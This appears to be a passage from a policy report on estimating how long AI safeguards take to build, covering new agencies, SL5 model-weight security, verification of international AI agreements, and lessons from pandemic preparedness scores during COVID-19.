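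A government could combine the two methods by setting up a voluntary institute immediately and passing a law while the institute hires and learns. In the invented timetable, having an agency already funded and staffed when the law passed would save 18 months.

Illinois will use private auditors to inspect large AI developers. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its annual independent audits begin in 2028, one and a half to two and a half years later. The state doesn't have to recruit a large inspectorate, but somebody has to train the auditors and agree on what they should check. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for a single investigation. If an audit takes about as long and the first one begins in January 2028, its findings will be ready that March at the earliest, which is more than a year late for overseeing companies that already rely on AI for much of their research.

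In the three completed cases, the working date took roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times as long to reach as the founding date.

| Institution | Proposal to founding | Proposal to first working check |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 3 years 7 months | 7 to 9 years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 months | 13 months |

Three cases are far too few to establish a general rule about institutions, and some of the checks are stronger than others. But the ratio is a reasonable first correction to a politician's promise that an agency will "exist" by a certain year.

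### What a crisis can do

Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, an assessor needs two estimates, one for ordinary politics and one for the period after a disaster. The second will be shorter, but it is a poor basis for planning when the institution is supposed to prevent that disaster.

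His own exception is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, it came into force in January 1989, and the first limits on the main chemicals applied from that July. Binding limits therefore took effect just over four years after that report, about half the time the IAEA took to carry out its first inspection.

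The start date matters here as much as it did for Anthropic's safety grades. Chemists had warned in 1974 that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer, so governments took 13 years from the first warning to the signature. They had also signed a framework convention in Vienna two months before the discovery was published, which gave them a forum for negotiations. Much of the slow work was already done by then, which is why governments could move quickly from the discovery to the signature.

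The Montreal Protocol was easier to establish because relatively few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were in prospect. It also relied on countries to report their own production and trade, so nobody had to build an inspectorate like the IAEA. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, but they have no substitute product to sell if governments restrict it. Chesterman also sees no consensus about the danger of AI, and even less willingness to coordinate than on climate change. Montreal is good evidence that a treaty can impose binding limits a little over four years after an alarming discovery, but an assessor would need to show that AI has similar advantages before treating it as the typical case.

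### Extrapolating the capability of whole states

An assessor could measure how quickly a country's government as a whole is becoming more capable, instead of timing one agency. The largest attempt at this, by Andrews and colleagues, covered 102 developing countries. They combined three data sources: ratings of corruption, law and order and bureaucratic quality from the Quality of Government Institute, the public-services score in the Failed State Index, and three of the Worldwide Governance Indicators. They rescaled each to run from 0 (typically Somalia's score) to 10 (typically Singapore's) and averaged them to get each country's level in 2012. To measure growth, they used the two sources that went back to 1996.

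They set the threshold for strong capability at 6.5, just above Uruguay's score and well below the 8 typical of a rich country. Only eight of the 102 countries had reached it. Another 45 were in the middle, and 49 were weak or very weak. Thirty-six of those 49 were getting worse. Of the 13 that were improving, only Niger, Guinea-Bissau and Liberia would become strong this century at their current rates.

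The calculation is the time-to-ready formula with a fixed requirement. Bangladesh scored 3.26 and was gaining 0.013 points a year:

(6.5 − 3.26) / 0.013 = 249 years

Andrews and colleagues report 244 years, presumably because they used unrounded figures. The rounding matters because any gain between 0.0125 and 0.0135 rounds to 0.013, and those two rates give 259 and 240 years.

They stress that this is arithmetic and not a forecast. Their estimates for Guatemala all start from the same present score but vary widely with the assumed rate of progress. If its recent downward trend continued, Guatemala would never reach 6.5. At its average rate since independence in 1839, which they had to infer from an assumed starting level, it would get there in 2584. If it improved as fast as a country at the 90th percentile, it would get there in 2108.

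Countries' rates of improvement are much less certain than their levels. The levels correlate above 0.83 between any two of the three sources, but the growth rates correlate at only 0.55 between the two long series. The average country lost 0.046 points a year in one long series and only 0.002 in the other, which its compilers rescale every year. That difference is more than three times Bangladesh's yearly gain, so using a different source could plausibly change its estimate from 249 years to never. The finding that most weak states were improving very slowly or not at all is more certain than any country's date. Andrews and colleagues report the same pattern with several other indicators.

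A straight-line projection also misses sudden changes. One of the sources gave Yemen a rating of 2.5 in 2013, and the state collapsed soon afterwards. The three fast improvers were recovering from extreme weakness, and two of them had declined since 2006. Liberia had scored zero on one measure in 1993, during a civil war, and peace can restore a police force faster than ordinary reform can improve one. *Capability Traps*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010), estimated that countries like Liberia would need hundreds or even thousands of years to match Singapore. At the rate implied by the 2016 paper, Liberia would take about 60 years. Neither estimate should determine when anyone starts building an agency.

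National averages are also a weak guide for AI because they may reveal little about a single specialist body. India scored 4.61 and was losing 0.022 points a year, so by the formula it would never become strong. Yet in 2014 India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars, and its Election Commission runs free elections for the world's largest electorate. The same state struggles to deliver schooling, health care and water, which depend on very many ordinary officials doing their jobs every day.

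For AI, the general score is therefore more relevant to some functions than to others. Getting every hospital and water company to install an urgent software fix is more like running a school system, so a weak national score is a good reason to expect a long lead time. A team of a hundred experts who test AI models is more like a space agency. Its lead time depends more on pay, access and political support, so the assessor should compare it with other small technical bodies.

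Small expert bodies can still fail if governments give them too much to do. Pritchett and colleagues warn of "premature load bearing", which means expecting a new organisation to handle complex tasks before it is strong enough, so that the strain weakens it. Such an agency may pass its first inspection on schedule and then fall behind as cases accumulate. An assessor can check for this by comparing how fast the agency's staff and duties are growing. If the duties are growing faster, the agency will probably begin performing its full function later than the first inspection suggests.

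## Estimating how long model security and treaty verification take to build

Past cases are a good guide to how long it takes to build an agency, but some safeguards have no close precedent. No company has yet shown that it can protect a leading AI model against the best hackers of a major state, and no inspectors have checked whether a rival country's data centres obey a treaty on AI. An assessor has to estimate these lead times by dividing each project into parts and finding the slowest.

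The slowest parts are usually *long-lead items*, which nobody can hurry much once the need is plain. A company can hire more guards in a few weeks, but it can't quickly get a shielded building, a new kind of chip or a workforce that investigators have vetted. Each item has a *latest safe start*:

latest safe start = arrival date − lead time

Suppose a company's models will become valuable enough in January 2030 for a major state to assign its best people to steal them. The company can work on all three items at once. When they are finished, it needs another six months to move its models into the building, cut the network connections and test everything. Those six months are the *activation time*, the time needed to switch on a safeguard whose slow parts are already in place.

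| Invented figures | Preparation | Activation | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with new security features | 36 months | 6 months | July 2026 |
| Shielded building | 30 months | 6 months | January 2027 |
| Vetted staff | 12 months | 6 months | July 2028 |

If the company orders the chips in January 2027, it will be ready in July 2030, six months late, no matter how early it finishes the rest. When the arrival date is uncertain, subtracting the lead time from an early plausible date is safer, because a plan that aims for the median date has about an even chance of being late.

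### Protecting models against the most capable states

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five levels of protection against the theft of a model's weights. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should also stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop state-backed hackers. *Security Level 5* (SL5) should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) says such an operation might be equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

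Thiergart and colleagues wrote a first draft of a standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The March 2026 draft covers only requirements with long lead times. They argue that keeping open the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now".

In their design, the weights are kept in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the weights out quickly. With invented figures, copying a two-terabyte model at 100 kilobytes a second would take about 230 days. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to send out.

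The building needs a continuous enclosure that shields against radio emissions, and every device inside has to use cables. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that including such features from the outset is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option. It also finds that the data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced states. For those sites, the latest safe start for some features is before construction begins.

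Chip designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep their memory private even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for this, and commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attacks. It is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

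Staffing may be the hardest item to schedule. The draft requires the highest of five clearance levels for anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two cleared people must be present at all times. But private employers can check only the records they may lawfully see, so companies may need government help or even a new law. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called American clearance processes too slow for AI companies, which also rely heavily on foreign staff. If vetting needs a new law, its lead time includes the slow legislative stages that delay new agencies.

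The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the project aims for activation within three to six months of a company's decision. It also says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research. The dates in the standard allow a rough estimate of the lead time. The start of 2028 is 22 months after March 2026, and the end of 2029 is 45 months after. If those dates mark when the option becomes available, adding the time for activation gives a total lead time of 25 to 51 months.

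If near-full automation arrives at the end of 2027, as Todd extrapolated, the latest safe start date was between September 2023 and November 2025. For Erdil's median date of 2040, it is after 2035. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late". Nobody has finished such a project, so all these lead times come from plans, and an assessor should treat them as minimums.

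RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more encouraging about one part of the problem, concluding that companies or governments could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The facilities would use strictly separated systems, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical components work correctly.

With proven technology, nothing has to be invented, but somebody still has to design and construct the building. RAND itself recommends starting detailed design and prototypes. So relying on proven technology doesn't necessarily conflict with Nevo's statement in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if national security depended on such protection tomorrow, the United States would still be years away.

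RAND's facilities also do less than the Task Force wants. They have fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted access. That may suit an emergency service that runs the same model every day, but not researchers who keep changing their code and training new models. The Task Force is mainly concerned with a company close to fully automated research, so securing a fixed model in use and securing ongoing research need separate lead times.

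The simpler facility could still help in an emergency. Nevo proposes small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. If one were ready, a company could use it to quickly secure a model whose danger becomes clear only after training, but the company's research would have to stop or continue under weaker protection.

### Verifying an agreement between rival states

The coordinated slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they could support can't start until each side can verify that the others have stopped, so its lead time includes the time needed to build verification.

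*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of such effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
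|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The paper makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't watch only the largest ones. It also assumes that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. If any of these assumptions is too pessimistic, verification should be easier than the paper predicts.

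Their proposal relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. If a file is changed, it no longer matches its commitment. A country's data centre produces commitments for its code, data and models without revealing any of them. Later the country supplies the files to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check that the files match the commitments, test whether the work broke the rules, and release only the result.

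Harack and colleagues describe two ways of producing the commitments. The first uses the "confidential computing" features that some leading AI chips already have, which let a chip prove what code it ran while keeping the data private. In the second, inspectors install devices in network equipment to record commitments for all the traffic. They think engineers might design, build and deploy devices of this general kind in as little as several months, because the devices don't have to be made in the most advanced factories. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how difficult, expensive or slow the network scheme would be to use on a large scale.

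Adding new features to AI chips would take several years. Suppose that manufacturers need three years to design and produce a chip with such a feature, that every new chip then has it, and that the world's AI computing power doubles each year. The new chips would supply half of all computing power four years after design begins, and three-quarters after five. The older chips would supply the remaining quarter, which would equal the world's whole stock when the new chips first appeared. That would be more than enough computing power for a country to cheat on a treaty.

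Governments wouldn't have to wait for any of this if they accepted cruder methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, finds that most approaches need years of research first, but that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras almost immediately. Chips that report their own location are less ready, because a well-funded attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake the signal.

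| Method | When governments could use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Now | They don't reliably reveal what a data centre is computing |
| Visiting inspectors and cameras | Almost immediately | Countries have to open sensitive sites |
| Security features on existing chips | Soon, for some chips | A determined state may defeat them |
| New devices in network equipment | Perhaps within months | Nobody has shown that they work on a large scale |
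| New features on AI chips | After several years | Old chips stay in use |

The lead time for treaty verification depends on how much intrusion governments will tolerate. In an emergency, they might let a rival's inspectors into their data centres, but a verification system that protects military secrets will take years to build.

The neutral data centre could also delay the rest. It would contain secrets from both sides, so it would need roughly the kind of security that the SL5 Task Force is trying to develop. If SL5 is late, the best form of verification will probably be late too.

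The Oxford estimate counts from the day governments begin a serious effort, and there was little sign of one when the report appeared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that most of the specific research problems had received little or no work by early 2025. The main exceptions were $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million in 2025. The report suggests pilots first, then attacks by world-class testers, and only then manufacture and adoption. An assessor who uses that order should add up the time each stage takes, because the stages don't overlap.

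These estimates also come partly from the same people. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, and Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force. The agreement between the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had made them. None of the estimates is based on a finished system.

### Activation time as a measure of readiness

Most ratings count the safeguards a company has already deployed. By that measure, model security has hardly improved recently. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. In December 2026, Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3.

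*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report put sophisticated insiders and states using novel attacks outside the scope of its current safeguards.

Work on specifications and prototypes has progressed in the meantime, but the activation time is still years rather than months. The Task Force has published its draft standard. The agenda for a July workshop from NIST (2026), the American standards institute, included talks on SL5, on a RAND standard for level 3 and on a government framework for data-centre security. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now building mock data centres in coordination with AI companies.

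Two hypothetical companies show why an assessor should record activation time as well as the deployed level. Company C is at SL3 and has made no preparations for a higher level. Company D is at SL2, but it has finished a shielded building, bought suitable chips and vetted its staff. D can therefore reach SL5 in six months, while C needs about four years. If states will try to steal their models in a year, only D can reach SL5 in time, yet an ordinary rating would put C ahead. The deployed level still matters because D is more exposed to criminals today.

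A company also has to maintain its preparations to keep its activation time short. Vetted employees leave, and the draft standard requires new screening every 13 months at the highest clearance level. New models may be too large for the chips that the company set aside. The company could check its estimate by moving a less important model into the secure facility once a year and timing the move.

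A company may prepare the option of SL5 security and never use it. SL5 would slow research and could rule out training across distant sites, because large data transfers between enclaves would require physical storage devices. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems and restricting employees' access. Mehta notes that these measures could slow development. A company would face these restrictions just when automated research made speed most valuable, and its competitors might not adopt them. Companies have already weakened their pledges to pause for similar reasons.

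Nevo argues for preparing anyway because building the tools doesn't itself slow AI progress, and governments could later require companies to use them. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep options open while the danger is uncertain. It is a good argument for starting now on the parts that take longest to build, but it doesn't make the decision to activate them more likely.

If activation takes six months, somebody also has to recognise the danger at least six months ahead, and Anthropic has admitted that it didn't notice a past acceleration until after it had happened. An assessor should therefore find out who can order activation, what evidence would oblige them to order it, and whether they could refuse because a competitor was catching up.

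## What pandemic preparedness scores showed before and after COVID-19

No AI disaster has yet shown whether countries with high AI readiness scores cope better than countries with low ones, but COVID-19 did test pandemic preparedness scores in this way. Several organisations scored countries' preparedness before the pandemic and have continued since, so their records show how fast the scores rise in ordinary years and how well they predicted which countries would cope.

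### Three ways of scoring a country

The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees the International Health Regulations (IHR), which require 196 countries to build the capacity to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. Each government scores itself every year on the 35 indicators in WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR)*. The indicators cover 15 capacities, including risk communication and health controls at airports and ports. A country's overall score is the average across the capacities, as a percentage.

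By 2014 few countries had met their obligations. WHO and its partners therefore adopted a second instrument, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in February 2016, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions*. The evaluation is voluntary. A country first scores itself. A team of foreign experts then visits ministries, hospitals and border posts and discusses the evidence with national staff. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*, which describes South Sudan's evaluation, reports that the team scores each of 48 indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).

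The Global Health Security (GHS) Index comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and its partners. Its researchers work from public documents, so they don't need a government's cooperation. The first edition appeared in October 2019, a few weeks before COVID-19, and ranked the United States first. Scores in the second edition, published in 2021, ranged from 16.0 to 75.9 out of 100.

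| Instrument | Who gives the scores | What they score | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The government | 35 indicators for 15 capacities | Every year |
| Joint External Evaluation | National staff, then visiting experts | 48 indicators in 19 areas (first edition) | About every five years, if the government agrees |
| GHS Index | Outside researchers | 37 indicators in six categories | 2019 and 2021 |

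Governments seem to overrate their own preparedness. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* reports that 163 countries gave themselves an average of 70% for emergency preparedness in 2017. Visiting experts gave the 74 countries they had evaluated an average of 2.2 out of 5 for the same capacity, just above the level called "limited". The two groups of countries differ, so the figures don't measure the gap exactly, but an assessor who used self-reports as the baseline would probably set it too high.

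### How fast the scores rose

The Regulations came into force in 2007, and WHO Europe's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2013) notes that they set a timeframe for building the capacities. Countries had five years, so there was both a required level and a deadline, which is not the case for AI. Most countries missed the deadline. In 2024, twelve years after it, the average self-reported score was still only 64%, according to WHO.

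Repeat scores allow a rough projection of when a country will reach a required level. Suppose that level is 80%. Uganda scored 50% in 2017 and 60% in 2021, according to *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan*. At 2.5 points a year, it would reach 80% in 2029. But progress was uneven across the 49 indicators, of which 17 rose, 31 stayed the same and one fell. An indicator for emergency preparedness remained at "no capacity" because nobody had finalised the draft national plan. The 2021 score was also a self-assessment, while visiting experts had taken part in 2017, so part of the gain may come from more lenient scoring.

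Sierra Leone's scores rose faster. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* reports self-assessed JEE scores of 44% in 2018, 51% in 2019 and 57% in 2020. In 2021 the country switched to a new, stricter edition of the tool and its score dropped to 51%. The projection depends heavily on how an assessor treats that drop.

| How the assessor treats Sierra Leone's scores | Yearly gain | Time to reach 80% |
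|---|---|---|
| Ignore 2021 and continue from 57% | 6.5 points | 3.5 years after 2020 |
| Start from 51% but keep the earlier pace | 6.5 points | 4.5 years after 2021 |
| Draw a straight line from 2018 to 2021 | 2.3 points | 12 years after 2021 |

The second method is the most sensible, since the country almost certainly didn't lose a year's progress by changing questionnaires. But it assumes the stricter questionnaire would have measured the same pace of progress in the earlier years, which nobody can check without rescoring the old evidence.

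In WHO's Western Pacific region, self-reported scores rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% within two years, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025). But an average over many countries can also change because more countries report. Between 2016 and 2017, the global average fell for all 13 capacities that governments then reported, while the number of countries in the average rose from 127 to 163. Capacity probably didn't fall everywhere at once. It is more likely that weaker countries had started to report.

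### The test that COVID-19 supplied

In the first months of the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores appeared to do worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Higher scores were weakly correlated with more deaths, at 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. The two instruments correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.82. Since two indices can agree and both fail to predict deaths, a 93% correlation between two AI readiness indices is not enough to show that either predicts outcomes.

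Those were early figures, and the virus had reached well-connected rich countries first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and Britain for longer. The correlation between GHS scores and deaths per person was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores now went with fewer deaths, as the index's makers would have expected. A researcher's conclusion about the index would therefore have depended on when the study ended.

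The most thorough negative result came from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Its estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, which had already corrected them for deaths that governments failed to report.

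Bollyky and colleagues examined infections per person and deaths per infection. They first adjusted both for conditions that governments can't quickly change. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and national income. For deaths per infection, they included age, body weight and smoking. They then tested whether the remaining differences between countries were linked to 12 measures of preparedness, seven of healthcare capacity and ten of social and political conditions. Neither the JEE nor the GHS Index had a meaningful link with either outcome, nor did their separate parts for prevention, detection and response. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also had low adjusted infection and fatality rates.

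Countries with more trust did have lower infection rates. Trust between people, measured by surveys that asked whether most people can be trusted, accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government accounted for 7.4%. If these links are causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Vaccination rates were also higher where people trusted each other and their government more, at least in the richer countries where vaccines were easy to get. Trust had no link with the chance that an infected person died.

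These effects are very large for a survey answer, and there are reasons to doubt their size. Trust between people is correlated with low corruption and low inequality, so it may be a proxy for them. Some of the surveys also took place during the pandemic, when a government's success could have raised trust as well as resulted from it. More than 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Still, the result makes sense for measures such as masks and distancing, which work only if millions of people cooperate. Responding to an AI incident might require the same cooperation if thousands of operators had to disconnect a system on an agency's advice, but much less if one company could fix the problem itself.

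### The reply from the index's defenders

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries, because these countries count deaths more completely and tend to have older populations, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

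They dealt with the first problem by using IHME's estimates of *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. For the second they calculated a ratio:

mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate

Two invented countries, E and F, each have 10 million people, with one million over 65 in E and three million in F. If the American death rates are 0.1% for younger people and 1.5% for older ones, the expected deaths are 9,000 + 15,000 = 24,000 in E and 7,000 + 45,000 = 52,000 in F. If 12,000 people then die in E and 26,000 in F, both countries have a ratio of actual to expected deaths of 0.5. F's crude death rate is more than twice E's, but F did as well as E given its older population.

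Across 183 countries, the correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. The results were almost the same with the 2019 scores, so they don't depend on improvements governments made after the virus arrived.

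Bollyky and colleagues corrected for both under-reporting and age, using estimates from the same institute, so the disagreement must have another source. Two differences in method probably account for some of it.

Bollyky and colleagues tested infections and deaths per infection separately. A score can be too weakly linked to each to pass a strict statistical test, yet be more clearly linked to deaths per person, which is the product of the two. For example, a hypothetical country with 15% fewer infections and 15% fewer deaths per infection would have 28% fewer deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also removed the effect of national income before testing the scores. Since rich countries tend to score higher, this attributes any effect that income and the score share to income alone. Ledesma and colleagues put income and the score into the same calculation, which divides the shared effect more fairly.

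Even so, their result is less secure than their conclusion implies. Because they tested 57 measures, they lowered the usual cutoff for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.0009 to avoid false positives. After the adjustment for income, the overall score's p-value was 0.0015, above that cutoff. A more serious problem appeared when they replaced IHME's death estimates with two others.

| Source of the death estimates | Change in mortality ratio for each 5 points on the GHS Index | 95% confidence interval |
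|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| WHO | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| *The Economist* | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

With the WHO and *Economist* figures, the link disappears. In countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *Economist* estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths, and they point to a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. In a 2024 follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues found that better-prepared countries record cases and deaths more fully, which supports part of this argument.

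However, IHME also has almost no direct death counts for much of Africa and Asia, so it estimates deaths there with a statistical model. If the model predicts more deaths where health systems are weak, it will create some of the link between low scores and high mortality. Resolving this would require knowing how many people died in the countries that didn't count deaths.

One way around this is to study only countries with good records, as Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) did in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. They used 59 countries with complete monthly death counts from 2015 to 2024. Across the whole group, countries with higher GHS scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging economies 47, and within each group the link was no longer significant in most years.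 The sample leaves out most poor countries, and splitting it makes a real effect harder to detect, but the result suggests that the index mostly distinguishes rich, well-run states from the rest.

### What a preparedness score can still tell

Both sides agree that these instruments were not designed to forecast deaths. The JEE is meant to find gaps for a national plan to fill, and Ledesma and colleagues call the GHS Index an inventory of resources and plans. The scores may also be more informative about ordinary outbreaks than about a global pandemic. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research covering 2010 to 2016 in which a 10% higher self-reported score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border disease events.

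The defence is reasonable, but it creates a problem for anyone using the scores to track progress towards readiness. If a country's score isn't meant to predict how it will fare, reaching 80 doesn't mean it is ready, and the time-to-ready formula gives only the date of an administrative milestone. The evidence supports using the total for broad comparisons, such as between a country at 30 and one at 70, but not for choosing between two rich countries at 60 and 66.

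The "risk environment" category of the GHS Index was the most useful for predicting deaths, although it is the furthest from medicine. It covers government effectiveness, inequality, infrastructure and public confidence. It had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio, at −0.59, and was the only category whose correlation held across all three sets of death estimates. Jang and colleagues also found it significant, along with early detection.

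The United States had the best overall preparedness score in the world, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 30th for risk environment and had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state strategies, early rules that held up testing, and mixed public messages. The country had laboratories and experts but failed to coordinate them, and a country that is home to the leading AI companies could fail in the same way.

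### Timing real outbreaks

Since 2021, some health agencies have used a target called 7-1-7 to measure how fast they act. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* defines it as detecting a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notifying public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and putting effective early response actions in place within 7 days of notification. The seven response actions include an initial investigation and an epidemiological analysis. An outbreak meets the target only if all three steps happen on time.

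*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* gives the first results, from a review of past outbreaks in five countries. The median times were 6 days for detection, less than a day for notification and 8 days for response. Only a minority of outbreaks met the full target, although these medians look close to it. Delays were most common at the local level, including in clinics. The review also found problems that a JEE might miss, such as communities that didn't trust the health system.

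Thailand has much more data because it adopted the 7-1-7 target nationwide in 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025.

| Stage | All events on time | Dangerous diseases on time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85% | 71% |
| Notification | 73% | 95% |
| Response | 83% | 99% |

Only 50% of events met the full target, although 85%, 73% and 83% passed the three individual stages. That is close to the rate expected if delays at the three stages were unrelated (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 = 0.52). No event in a hotel met the full target. For dangerous diseases, the system performs excellently once someone has noticed the outbreak, so there is little to gain from further training in response and much more from earlier detection.

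These figures are also better than most index scores for tracking change over time. Assuming that events are independent, an assessor comparing two periods with 1,435 events each could be fairly confident that a change of about 4 percentage points was real. For a country with 40 outbreaks in each period, the change would have to be about 22 points.

The target counts from the date an outbreak emerges, which investigators have to work out afterwards because nobody sees it happen. For Tanzania's outbreak of Marburg virus in 2023, *Implementation of early warning, alert and response* counted from the first known patient's first symptoms. If there was an earlier patient whom nobody found, the true delay was longer. Outbreaks that are never detected don't enter the figures, so a country's record can improve if it loses the clinics that would have reported the outbreaks that took longest to detect.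 An agency that timed AI incidents in this way would face the same difficulty.

### A hundred days to a vaccine

The 100 Days Mission aims to have safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to its authorisation in Britain. A hundred days is far too short to invent a vaccine from nothing, so the goal is possible only if researchers have already developed candidates for related viruses and arranged the trials and factories. The mission therefore sets a target for activation time, which is how long it takes to put those preparations to use.

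The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), an independent body that promotes the mission, reports on progress every year. Its fourth report counted six new diagnostic tests and one treatment among recent approvals, according to Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic*. The fifth, in January 2026, was more pessimistic, and IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) warns that readiness is becoming more fragile. Budget cuts and the closure of major American programmes had disrupted work on all three kinds of product, and Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports that the 100-day target is out of reach in many areas.

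A few months later, the mission was tested by an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. Scientists had identified the virus in Uganda in 2007, but it still had no approved vaccine when the outbreak became known in 2026. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, attribute this to a lack of investment, since the technology existed. In early November, well over 100 days into the epidemic, two more candidate vaccines were only about to join a trial. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November.

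Hardly anyone acted on the nineteen years' warning, so it did not shorten the lead time. Toner's adaptation buffer depends on somebody starting work when the warning comes, and drug companies had little reason to start work on a rare virus in a poor region. Work on defences against AI misuse could be delayed in the same way if no customer will pay for them in advance.

### What happened after the emergency

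Governments and donors spent heavily on preparedness after COVID-19 but did not sustain that spending. Foreign aid for health was an estimated 30% to 40% lower in 2025 than before aid cuts, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Warns World Set to Miss Every Global Health Target by 2030*.

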